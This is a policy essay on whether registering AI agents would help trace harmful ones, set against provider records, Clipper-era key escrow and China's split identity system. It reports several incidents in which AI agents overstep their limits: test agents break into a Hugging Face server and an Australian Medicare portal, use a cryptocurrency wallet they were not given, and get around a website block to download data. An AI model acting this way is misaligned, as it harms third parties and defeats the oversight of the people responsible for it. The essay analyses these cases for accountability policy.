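OpenAI had missed chances to stop its agents before the attack began. Its monitoring flagged suspicious activity in the test environment on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal server. They shut the server down, but the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. Registering the agents would not have changed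 any of these decisions.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament.

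| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI finds the breach in a review of old test and training runs | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 10 to 11 September | About a day and a half |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

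The table has no row for identifying whose agent it was because OpenAI found the breach in its own records. The agency apparently did not know anything was wrong until it read the email. If the agent had been registered and had signed every request, the portal would have stored strong evidence, but nobody would have had a reason to look at it.

A duty to tell victims within three days of discovering a breach would have saved at least 26 days. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

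By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September.

Registration might have helped more with the wallet than with the Medicare portal. If whoever received the payment had asked for a credential and kept it, the wallet's owner could have started tracing the agent in June, without waiting for OpenAI. But the owner would still have had to notice the loss, and the payment system would not have required a credential. Hadfield and colleagues list the lack of an identity layer among the dangers of cryptocurrencies.

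In late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026). The companies already know whose agents these are, but they seem to be slowed by having to find the harmful actions among an enormous number of harmless ones. OpenAI has introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies also publish regular reports on their models in use, which could include how often agents try to escape. Either measure would address this delay more directly than a registry.

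However, these cases make existing records look better than they are. A company that searches its own logs will find its own agents, and an attack that nobody has traced can't appear on OpenAI's list. Outsiders sometimes trace attacks too. Deutscher reports in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (2026) that researchers linked further attacks to OpenAI's agents in September. But OpenAI also had no motive to use a false name, unlike a criminal.

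### What provider accounts reveal about criminals

When a provider runs a model on its own computers, the customer's account may include an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Police who know which provider to ask can often use these details to trace an agent to a person without a registry.

In mid-2025 a single attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from 17 organisations over about three months. Some of the ransom demands exceeded half a million dollars. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) notes that Anthropic disrupted the attacker only after considerable harm had occurred. Still, Anthropic could connect the 17 break-ins to one user, which any victim alone would have found hard to do. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-2002, a label that doesn't reveal whether the company knows the person's name.

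Registration would have identified the attacker to Anthropic only if the attacker had registered under their own name. The attacker had already used a stolen login for a private network, and someone willing to do that would probably register with a stolen identity or pay another person to register.

Provider records can also identify the wrong person. In October 2026 the security company Symantec found an attack agent that hijacks AI models (Poireault, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, 2026). If the agent takes over a model through an honest customer's account, the provider's records will identify that customer. A registry would do the same if the hijacked account came with the customer's credential.

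Investigators can learn quite a lot from what an attack leaves behind. Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, whose tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. Investigators identified the language one group spoke and linked the 12 agents to one operator without a registry. A court would also need a name, but it's hard to imagine either attacker registering.

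### Agents that a duty would miss

Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computer, with no account and no provider keeping logs. A government could require people to register agents built on these models, but it would rarely notice if someone didn't.

Much of this private use is innocent. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with hosted models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Under universal registration, it would have had to register its analysis agents during an emergency, even though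 they dealt with nobody outside the company.

A government could instead check the identity of people who rent powerful computers. Hadfield and colleagues list renting AI chips among the activities for which an agent might have to provide more than an ID. This check would cover some people who run large open-weight models, but not those who own their hardware or run models small enough for a laptop.

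Registration laws have little effect on people who run agents from another country. Local services can refuse foreign agents, but they will then turn away many legitimate customers. If services accept foreign registrations, a fraudster can choose the registry with the weakest identity checks.

An agent that shops through its owner's browser and login looks much like the owner, and the shop already has the owner's account details. A registry might help show whether the person or the agent placed an order, but it would do little to establish whose account was used. If the login is stolen, as in the Hugging Face attack, tracing the account leads to the wrong person, and the agent is unlikely to correct the mistake.

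Finally, there are agents that nobody admits to running, like the unclaimed one in Arbel and colleagues' household example. A similar problem arose with a service that OpenAI's agents used in the July attack. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of the service on 30 July. An unknown third party had set it up and labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing hacking test. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about AIs that have no human principal and run themselves on poorly monitored computers. A registry would have no principal to record for them.

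### Refusing agents without a credential

Because governments can't easily find unregistered agents, the services those agents use would have to do most of the enforcement. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents need resources such as money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If so, a rule requiring banks and data centres to refuse unregistered agents would hinder even those whose owners live abroad or can't be found.

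Refusal can also prevent harm, which is better for the victim than tracing it afterwards. But it doesn't stop every agent. In another of OpenAI's 19 cases, a government website blocked an agent's request, but the agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could drive agents to less regulated financial systems, where they would be harder to trace.

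The larger difficulty is that a service can't ask for a registration unless it knows the visitor is an agent, and an agent using an ordinary browser can pass for a customer. A shop that wants to keep unregistered agents out therefore has to ask every visitor without a credential to show they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this burden and want identity systems to keep it small.

The burden on human visitors depends on how a service checks that they are not agents. A picture puzzle takes a few seconds and reveals almost nothing about the person, but it is useless if agents can solve it. An identity document check is harder to get around, but it reveals who the visitor is. If services come to rely on such checks, a law about agents could stop people who have never used one from browsing anonymously.

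### Do unregistered agents stand out?

Supporters of registration can reply that it would help even if every criminal ignored it. Once harmless agents carry credentials, services and police can concentrate on agents without them. Whether this works depends on how many harmless agents register.

In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 visits from agents in a month, 100 of the visits are harmful, and no harmful agent registers.

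| Harmless agents that register | Unregistered agent visits | Share that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 1% |
| Half | 5,050 | 2% |
| 90% | 1,090 | 9% |
| 99% | 199 | 50% |

If only half of the harmless agents register, a missing credential gives the shop very weak evidence that an agent is harmful. Even if 90% register, ten out of eleven unregistered visits are harmless. The argument is convincing only when nearly all of them register, so it supports strong pressure to register but does little to justify a voluntary scheme with modest take-up.

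The table's figures also depend on the shop being able to tell agents from people. Suppose it also gets 100,000 visits from people and uses a test that catches 90% of unregistered agents but wrongly rejects 2% of people. If 90% of harmless agents were registered, the test would reject 981 agent visits and 2,000 visits by people. Only 90 of those 2,981 visits, or 3%, would be from harmful agents. The shop might accept this if a harmful visit were very costly, but it would lose many customers.

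This argument is in tension with the case for tracing, because unregistered agents stand out most if criminals stay off the register, but a registry can trace only the criminals who are on it. A harmful agent registered in someone else's name would not stand out, and its credential might make it look more trustworthy than an honest agent without one.

### How many more cases a registry would solve

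A rough calculation with invented figures shows how these problems combine. Suppose that agents commit 1,000 harmful acts and that half come from registered agents. Of those 500 acts, 90% leave an attribution record, and 90% of those 450 records lead to the right principal. The registry can therefore trace 405 of the 1,000 acts.

But some of these would have been traceable anyway. If provider accounts would already have revealed the principal in 80% of the 405 cases, the registry's real contribution is the other 20%, or 81 cases. As a formula:

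added cases = *N* × *r* × *a* × *p* × (1 − *e*)

Here *N* is the number of harmful acts, *r* the share committed by registered agents, *a* the share of those acts that leave a record, *p* the share of records that lead to the right principal, and *e* the share of the resulting traces that existing provider accounts would have produced anyway. The next table changes each assumption separately by ten percentage points in the registry's favour.

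| Assumption changed | From | To | Cases added | Gain over 81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful acts by registered agents (*r*) | 50% | 60% | 97 | 16 |
| Acts that leave a record (*a*) | 90% | 100% | 90 | 9 |
| Records that lead to the right principal (*p*) | 90% | 100% | 90 | 9 |
| Traces available without a registry (*e*) | 80% | 70% | 122 | 41 |

The share of traces already available through provider accounts matters most. If none were available that way, the registry would add all 405 cases, but if 95% were, it would add about 20. Perfect records and perfect identity checks together would raise the number of added cases only from 81 to 100. A government that spends heavily on face scans to improve *p* may be improving one of the least important terms.

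The formula also doesn't show that *r* and *e* are connected. People who register an agent that later does harm will often be honest customers whose agent made a mistake, and they probably have a provider account in their own name. People who run agents on downloaded models have no such account, but those who mean harm are also less likely to register.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful acts come from agents on hosted models and 200 from agents on downloaded ones. Provider accounts are enough to trace 95% of the first group and none of the second. If registered agents commit half of the acts in each group, the registry adds 97 traced cases. If they instead commit 60% of the hosted group and 10% of the downloaded group, they still account for 500 acts, but the registry adds only 36 traced cases, because fewer of those acts are ones that only the registry could trace.

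The calculation also does not account for harm that nobody notices, as at the Medicare portal. If victims notice 60% of the harmful acts committed by each kind of agent, the original 81 falls to 49.

However, the number of cases doesn't measure how quickly a principal could be identified. Provider accounts might eventually have revealed the principal in 324 of the 405 traced cases, but a shop that doesn't know which provider to ask could wait months for an answer that a registry might give in a day. That benefit could be considerable when a fraudster is still active. But signed requests from providers could save much of that time without a central list of customers.

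The incidents of 2026 don't establish a value for *e*. OpenAI's disclosures suggest it is close to 100% when a provider investigates its own agents, but the criminal cases suggest it may be much lower when someone is hiding. Before building a registry, a government could estimate *e* by sampling solved and unsolved complaints that involve agents and checking how often providers' records lead to the right person. The same kind of audit would suit SIM registers.

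## Holding names under seal: lessons from key escrow

A registry used to identify the principals behind harmful agents also holds the names of people whose agents do no harm. To protect those names, a custodian could hold them in escrow and release one only under, for example, a court order. In 1993 the US government proposed a similar scheme for phone calls, which would be encrypted with keys held in escrow for the police. The plan failed, but the dispute over it produced most of the arguments people still use about storing secrets for the state.

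### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that the government could decrypt, and AT&T agreed to use it instead. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced this alternative as the Clipper chip, a voluntary product that would keep calls private without shielding criminals.

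Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how the police would listen to an encrypted call:

1. The two phones agree on a session key, a secret number for that call only, and use it to encrypt what both people say.
2. The chip in each phone also sends a short access field. This contains the chip's identifier and a copy of the session key that only the chip's own device key can unlock. The chip encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips share.
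3. Police with a wiretap order run the call through a special computer that has the family key. They can now read the chip's identifier but still can't hear the call.
4. They send the identifier to two escrow agents, each of which holds one component of the device key. They also certify their legal authority for the wiretap, which a government attorney must confirm.
5. The escrow agents supply their components. The computer combines them into the device key, unlocks the session key and decrypts the call.

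The device key was 80 binary digits long. If each escrow agent had held 40 of the digits, a thief who robbed one of them would have had only the other 40 to guess. That leaves about 1.1 trillion possibilities, which a computer can search. Instead, each component was itself 80 digits long, and the key *K* was a combination of the components *A* and *B*:

*K* = *A* ⊕ *B*

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the digits in each position and writing 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If *A* were 0110 and *B* were 1101, *K* would be 1011. Someone with only *A* would know nothing about *K*, because for every possible *K* there is a *B* that produces it.

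The White House (1994) chose NIST and a division of the Treasury as the escrow agents. Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would be the first user of the keys. Splitting the keys between them therefore protected callers from a thief or a corrupt official in one agency, but much less from a government determined to misuse both.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, had reviewed the technology for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. They list many safeguards but do not assess how well these would work. Two escrow officers were needed to open a safe, and the people who held the key components had no machine that could decrypt calls. The police had to erase the device key when their authority for the wiretap ended. At first, escrow officers would carry the components to the police on disks. A later version was to send them electronically,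 so that police could decrypt a call within two hours of certifying their authority.

The legal protection was weaker. The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) gave people under surveillance no new rights. Breaking the procedures was not in itself a reason for a court to exclude evidence from an otherwise lawful wiretap. An agent registry could easily have the same gap. If a custodian released a name without the required court order, the person named would need some remedy, such as compensation or the right to ask a court to exclude the evidence.

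### Why Clipper failed

When NIST announced the final standard in February 1994, its deputy director acknowledged that the "vast majority" of public comments were negative. He attributed many of them to misunderstanding or to doubts that the standard would stay voluntary. According to the Federal Register (1994), 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies also complained that the government had proposed the standard without announcing the details of the escrow system.

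People had some reason to doubt that Clipper would stay voluntary. In 1993 the White House didn't rule out restricting stronger encryption if Clipper failed to solve the problem, and it declined to say that Americans were entitled to unbreakable encryption. By 1994 officials were promising not to seek new limits. People who worry that Estonia's optional code for agents will become compulsory similarly doubt that a promise will last.

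Demand was also weak. AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product, and the government had to promise to buy many of them. The device cost more than $1,000, while encryption software was becoming almost free. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so most experts couldn't check it, though a small group of outside reviewers found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. Criminals had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the government had said it could decrypt. Denning and Smid accepted that people set on avoiding government access could encrypt their calls another way.

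In 1994 Blaze found that users could defeat the access mechanism while keeping the chip's strong encryption. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective. Blaze thinks escrow would probably have failed even with a mechanism that was harder to defeat, because of its cost and because a database of everyone's keys would attract thieves.

Foreign competition made the policy harder to sustain. The government relied mainly on export controls, which kept American companies from selling strong encryption abroad unless it included escrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that companies complained of losing customers to foreign firms that faced no such restrictions. Many businesses wanted a way to recover lost keys, but they didn't want the government to decide who could hold them. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the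 threat to American technology companies' global growth finally ended the policy. The digital-rights group EFF puts more weight on public opposition and considers the Clipper proposal dead by 1996. The government kept trying other forms of escrow until about 2000, when it relaxed the export rules.

Clipper failed commercially, but an agent registry could attract the millions of users that Clipper never had. Two people who wanted a private call could choose other encryption without asking anyone else, whereas a fraudster who wants a laptop has to satisfy the shop, and the shop can insist on a credential. Credentials are also software, so they are cheap once somebody has paid for the identity check. Any flaw in the registry's escrow could therefore affect those millions of users.

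### The case against escrowed keys

The most influential critique, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), came from eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze. Law enforcement wanted access to calls and stored files at any hour, within two hours of a request and without the user's knowledge. The group asked what any system that met those requirements would need, rather than examining one particular design. All eleven returned to the question with four others in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after British and American leaders had called for access to encrypted messages and phones.

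A custodian must store keys for a long time and keep them within easy reach to answer requests at any hour. One person's key may not be worth stealing, but a collection of millions justifies an expensive attack. A corrupt or blackmailed employee may already have the access needed to steal keys. Splitting the keys reduces these risks, but the 1997 report estimated that it would at least double the custodians' costs. The pieces must also be brought together somewhere, and a thief could steal the complete key there.

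The 2015 report went further and argued that police would need keys too quickly for splitting them or storing them offline to be practical. Clipper's designers planned to split keys and still respond within two hours by replacing the disks in safes with electronic links between the escrow agents and the police. Those links would have given attackers a new way in. Abelson and colleagues cited the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management as evidence that attackers do steal from important government databases. *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) discusses reports that Chinese hackers may have reached the systems American networks use for court-ordered wiretaps.

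Giving the police a way in adds complexity to encryption, which is already hard to get right. The NSA, perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world, designed Clipper, and outsiders still found flaws in it. A mandate in 2015 would have required hundreds of thousands of developers to build and test access features, and the secrecy of police access would have made testing harder.

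Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of creating a new key for each session and destroying it afterwards so that someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep a key that would decrypt them. Many modern systems use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so a custodian who could read messages could also forge them.

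The 1997 report projected that a worldwide system would involve thousands of products and custodians, and perhaps 100 million internet users by 2000. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might request keys. For each request, a custodian would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then deliver the right key securely and record what it had done. Everyone who used encryption would share the cost of these checks. If criminals took over an official account at just one agency in a thousand, they could send genuine-looking requests from 17 agencies.

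If the FBI can obtain keys, Britain, China and Russia will want them too. The 2015 report asked whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give access to the Chinese police, and who would decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part. The report suggested that this might be the greatest obstacle, and no cryptographic design can remove it.

The two reports rely on experience and examples. They don't estimate how often an escrow system would fail, or weigh those failures against the crimes it might solve. A new edition of the first report, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), described its main finding as "substantively unchallenged" after a year, but this was the escrow critics' assessment of their own work. Still, the reports asked governments for a concrete design that experts could test,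 which is a reasonable demand of anyone who says the risks are manageable.

### How defenders replied

Denning and Smid argued that wiretaps had been essential in cases of organised crime, terrorism and corruption, and that encryption without escrow would deprive investigators of them. They thought Clipper's overlapping safeguards made the risk of unauthorised access negligible. A dishonest officer at one escrow agent would have needed help from the other agent and from somebody with a decryption machine. These safeguards are a good protection against a lone insider, but not against a government that controls both agents and the machine.

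The White House stressed that Clipper gave the police no new legal powers, since they would still need authority for each wiretap. That was true, but critics worried mostly about people using the system without authority.

NIST's reply to Blaze also compared Clipper with the phones people already had, which gave most Americans' calls almost no protection. An escrowed phone would have improved their privacy, but AT&T had been ready to sell a phone without escrow, which would have been more private still. Supporters of an agent registry could likewise compare it with current practice, because AI providers already hold many customers' names next to detailed logs of what their agents did. A sealed register would improve on that only if it replaced some of those records instead of adding another database.

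The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) took a middle position. It pointed out that escrow doesn't require weak encryption, because the police can get in without breaking the code, but it concluded that the advantages of more widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that the government explore escrow for its own communications, which would have produced some evidence before the public had to depend on it. An agency that wants a registry of everyone's agents could likewise start by registering its own.

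Later experience also counted against the police's forecasts. In 1992, according to the 2015 report, an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps might be understandable. Blaze found that investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They got it by other means, often through the computers on which people read their messages. The 2010 figure predates default encryption in popular messaging apps, so it doesn't settle the present dispute.

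### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, The Washington Post reported the following month. Apple's Advanced Data Protection option encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them. Apple stopped offering it in Britain instead of building a way in. The 2015 report had warned that access mandates might lead companies to use less encryption, and this order led Apple to offer less of it to British customers.

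The order also caused a dispute between governments because it reportedly covered users outside Britain. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that British officials had issued a new order in September, covering only British users' data. In June 2025, more than thirty years after Clipper, the European Commission published plans for a 2026 technology roadmap to look for ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data without weakening security.

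British law generally forbids a company from revealing that it has received such an order. If the same law applied to an agent registry, a government could demand wider access to names than the registry's published rules describe, without the people on the register finding out.

### What changes when the secret is a name

Name escrow has a similar structure to key escrow, but it reveals who was behind an agent rather than what people said. In the case of the laptop ordered with a stolen card, the police could learn the customer's name from the registry, but they couldn't use it to read the customer's email.

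| | Clipper | Agent registry with escrowed names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier that others can record | The chip's identifier, readable with the family key | The agent's identifier or pseudonym |
| Secret in escrow | The device key | The link to the principal's name |
| What investigators need as well | A recording of the encrypted call | A service's attribution record |
| What they learn | What both callers said | Who was behind the recorded action |
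| What a victim can do after a leak | Change phones before the next call | Very little, because the name stays the same |

The arguments about complexity and forward secrecy weaken most when applied to a registry of names. Storing a name doesn't change how an agent encrypts its messages, so a bug in the registry wouldn't expose the messages. The registry also doesn't need an agent's private key. The 1997 report explained that nobody has a good reason to keep a spare copy of a signing key, since an owner who loses one can get a new one. In the laptop case, a copy would do harm because the customer could claim that someone at the registry had signed the order.

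The same report contrasted key escrow with certification, in which an organisation vouches for other people's public keys. A thief who steals a certifier's signing key can forge certificates, but one who steals an escrow agent's stored keys may be able to read every customer's secrets. A registry that only issued credentials would have the smaller problem. One that also stored names would fall in between, because a thief could learn who owns which agent but couldn't read their messages or sign in their place.

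The argument about a concentrated target is also weaker for a registry, if the law allows enough time. Police on a wiretap want to understand a conversation as it happens, but a shop that has lost €1,400 can wait several days for a name. A custodian could therefore keep the names offline and have staff examine each request. If an agent is still doing damage, the registry can revoke its credential in the meantime without naming anyone. A law that promised the police an answer within two hours would remove this advantage.

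Custodians of names can also be more open than custodians of keys. A wiretap is useless if the suspect knows about it, so key escrow had to work without the user's knowledge. Abelson and colleagues thought this removed the best safeguard against misuse, the vigilance of the key's owner. In a dispute over a laptop, a custodian could often tell the customer about the request and let them object before releasing the name. Some criminal cases would still require secrecy.

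Other objections to key escrow apply fully to sealed names. A dishonest employee can sell names as easily as keys. A custodian would receive requests from the same thousands of police forces and have just as much trouble telling real ones from forgeries. Someone who wanted to expose a whistleblower could pose as a detective investigating the whistleblower's agent. The list of requests also needs protection, since it shows whom the police are investigating. The 2015 report mentions that Chinese hackers got into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which Chinese intelligence agents the Americans had noticed.

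Foreign demands for names are at least as difficult to handle as foreign demands for keys. A German company whose purchasing agents deal with American suppliers may not want an American custodian to hold the names of the employees behind those agents. If the custodian is German, American police will want a way to get names from it, and so will the police of countries that jail journalists. The registry would need rules about which foreign courts it obeys, and a company with offices in several countries might receive orders that contradict those rules.

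He and colleagues test China's two-agency design against the same critique. They say that dividing the record answers the argument about a concentrated target and partly answers the one about complexity, but concede that it doesn't address the worry that building a means of lawful access makes such access normal and permanent. Their assessment is fair for theft from one agency, but the argument about targets also applies to officials who can legitimately order both agencies to open their records.

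In one way, escrowed names are more dangerous than escrowed keys. Clipper's rules required the police to erase a device key after the wiretap, so they could no longer use it to decrypt calls. But a detective can't be made to forget a name, so if the custodian releases the wrong one, the exposure can't be undone.

### How attribution records narrow the difference

How much the police learn from a released name depends on what services have recorded. Suppose an agent asks an online pharmacy 30 questions about an illness and then orders a medicine. If the pharmacy keeps a signed record of the order alone, the police learn only who bought the medicine. But if it keeps a signed record of every message, they can link the whole conversation, and the medical history it contains, to a named patient, learning nearly as much as they would have from a wiretap.

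They may even learn more, because a wiretap normally captures only what people say after it begins, while attribution records can go back years. Someone who was under no suspicion when their agent asked those questions could still have them read out in court. This brings back part of the problem with forward secrecy, because the pharmacy has kept a readable copy of the conversation even if the agent has destroyed its session keys. He and colleagues describe the records that services keep under the Chinese system as data that authorities can demand, and say openly that this is by design.

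The amount that a single release exposes also matters. One Clipper device key unlocked every call that the police had recorded from that phone, including what the other person said. An agent that uses the same identifier at 20 services creates a comparable risk, because releasing its owner's name once identifies the owner in all 20 sets of records. With pairwise pseudonyms, where the agent uses a different pseudonym at each service, the custodian could confirm who was behind the pharmacy order without revealing the other 19 pseudonyms. The 1997 report described a similar tradeoff for keys, in which narrower keys give more control over what the police can read but require the police to make more requests.

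A custodian could undo this protection by letting investigators search by name. Instead of asking who ordered the laptop, an investigator could give the registry a person's name, get the pseudonyms of all their agents, and collect the matching records from each service. Clipper's escrow agents couldn't have run such a search on their files, because they filed key components by chip, not by owner. The custodians of a name registry could, unless the law forbade it or they stored the names in a form that made it impractical. But if the pharmacy had already deleted the agent's questions, even a successful search would find only the order.

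## Dividing the record between several custodians

If one custodian holds a sealed register, anyone who can hack, bribe or give orders to that custodian can open every entry. When the record is divided, several custodians must take part before anyone learns a name. China has built a national system for AI agents on this principle, and cryptographers have designed stricter versions of it.

### Five ways to hold the link

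The link between an agent and its principal could be stored in a public register, in one sealed database, in the separate files of two institutions, in a threshold scheme or on the principal's phone. The choice matters a great deal to the shop that lost a €1,400 laptop to an agent using a stolen card.

With a public register, the shop can look up the agent, read the name and know whom to sue. But the shop can also look up every honest customer, and so can an abusive former partner. Everyone can already see the names, so a hacker has no reason to break in.

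With one sealed database, the shop needs a court to order the custodian to release the name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and, if an agent has caused harm, disclose all or part of it under due process. They also warn that centralised registries could expose sensitive information.

In an institutional split, one body keeps the names, another keeps the agent records, and a shared reference number links the two. A threshold scheme encrypts the names and divides the key between custodians so that, for example, any three of five can decrypt a name together. It uses mathematics to keep custodians from acting alone, while the institutional split relies on rules.

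If users hold their own credentials, their names stay with them and they decide what to show. The EU's digital identity wallet works this way for people. He et al. see three problems with relying on it for agents. The user can choose to disclose nothing, an agent may make thousands of decisions that nobody could review one by one, and a court has no other way to get the name if the user refuses or disappears. A shop could ask for a name or a deposit before selling anything expensive, but a shop that didn't would have almost no redress against a fraudster.

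| Design | Who can identify a principal alone | What one breach reveals | How the shop gets redress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public register | Anyone | Nothing that wasn't public | Looks up the name and sues |
| One sealed database | The custodian | Every name and its agents | Gets a court to order the custodian to release the name |
| Institutional split | Neither institution | Names without agents, or agents without names | Gets a legal authority to obtain both halves |
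| Threshold scheme | No custodian | One share of the key, useless without others | Gets enough custodians to approve |
| Credentials held by the user | Only the user | One user's details | Relies on the user, or on a name or deposit taken in advance |

The issuer of a credential has to check the user's identity first, and its files may show whom it checked. Someone who stole those files would learn who had a credential, though not necessarily which agents used it.

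Sealing the record in any form disadvantages victims. Under the Chinese design, a defrauded shop can't find out by itself who is responsible and has to persuade an authority to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this by arguing that a route open to victims would also be open to the businesses the design is meant to keep out. The defence is reasonable, but police may not bother with a €1,400 fraud. Unless the law also lets a civil court order a trace, many victims of small frauds will be no better off with a sealed register than with none.

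### How China's system links an agent to a person

Three state bodies take part in China's national agent-identity layer. The Ministry of Public Security holds the names. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, holds the links to agents and has a majority stake in the joint venture that runs the service. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain, gives each agent an address but holds neither the names nor the links.

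The ministry's half was designed for people, not agents. Order No. 173 (2025), which the ministry issued with the agreement of five other government bodies, set up a public service that checks people against their legal identity documents. The order took effect on 15 July 2025. The service can issue a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to a person without displaying any identity details, so websites can confirm they are dealing with a real person.

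Suppose that Lin, an invented customer, wants to link a shopping agent to her identity.

1. Lin opens the State Information Center's app, which passes her to the ministry's app. The ministry checks her identity and her face.
2. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but not her name. The Center always receives the same number for Lin, while any other organisation would receive a different one.
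3. The Center gives Lin a digital identifier. She installs its connector software on her own device, where the agent keeps a key pair.
4. The Center records the agent's public key with Lin's reference number and issues a credential that contains neither the number nor her name.
5. When a shop requires proof of registration, the agent uses the credential to create a fresh proof. The shop stores it and learns only that a verified person is behind the agent.

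If the agent then commits fraud, a legal authority traces it in two steps. It takes the agent's identifier from the shop's record and compels the Center to hand over the matching reference number. It then compels the ministry to supply the name matching that number. Only the authority ever has both the identifier and the name. For a company's agent, a national register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

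This protects Lin well against businesses, which have no name to leak or sell. It also protects her if thieves break into only one agency. The Center's file lists agents and reference numbers, and the ministry's lists names and reference numbers, so a thief would need both to connect Lin to her agent. Because Lin's number doesn't change, a copy of the Center's file stolen this year could still be matched with a copy of the ministry's file stolen five years later.

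Splitting the record gives less protection against the police. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police, so in a fraud investigation one of the two custodians may belong to the same organisation as the investigators. The Center could then be the only outside body that must receive an order. He et al. describe the legal authority as a separate party that compels each agency in turn, which may fit a court better than a police bureau.

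An authority could also search the two files in the opposite direction, using Lin's name to get her reference number from the ministry and then using that number to get a list of all her agents from the Center. He et al. mention an alternative that would make this harder, in which the ministry would issue a new number for each agent. But the Center could then no longer easily cut off all of one person's agents, and tracing several agents to the same person would be more complicated.

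The Center does not know registrants' names, partly because the system's builders chose the anonymous mode of the ministry's service. The service can also return plain names to government agencies with specific legal authorisation. If the Center later obtained that authorisation and switched modes, it would hold both halves of the record for everyone who registered after that.

### What the builders concede

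He and colleagues raise most of the objections to their system themselves. They call the barrier between the two agencies institutional, meaning that laws and procedures keep the files apart and no technical control would block an improper order. The state could also join the files in bulk if the law allowed it. Both custodians, like the Clipper chip's two agencies, answer to one government, which can compel both.

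The system also has no combined audit. The Center can log which reference number it surrendered and under what authority, and the ministry can log which number it resolved. An auditor who combined the logs could see which agent belonged to which person, so the separation that protects privacy also prevents anyone from checking a trace from beginning to end. He and colleagues say the system still needs an oversight body with the power to demand and compare both logs.

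A weaker audit might be possible without joining the files. If each agency recorded the number of the legal order it acted on, an auditor could compare the two lists without seeing any agents or names. If a name was released under an order that never reached the Center, that order's number would appear on only one list. The comparison wouldn't catch an improper order that went to both agencies, so someone would still have to examine the orders.

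The system does not notify people who have been traced. He and colleagues argue that only the legal authority could do so, since neither agency has all the information. But the ministry knows whose name it released, so the law could presumably require it to notify that person once the investigation ends.

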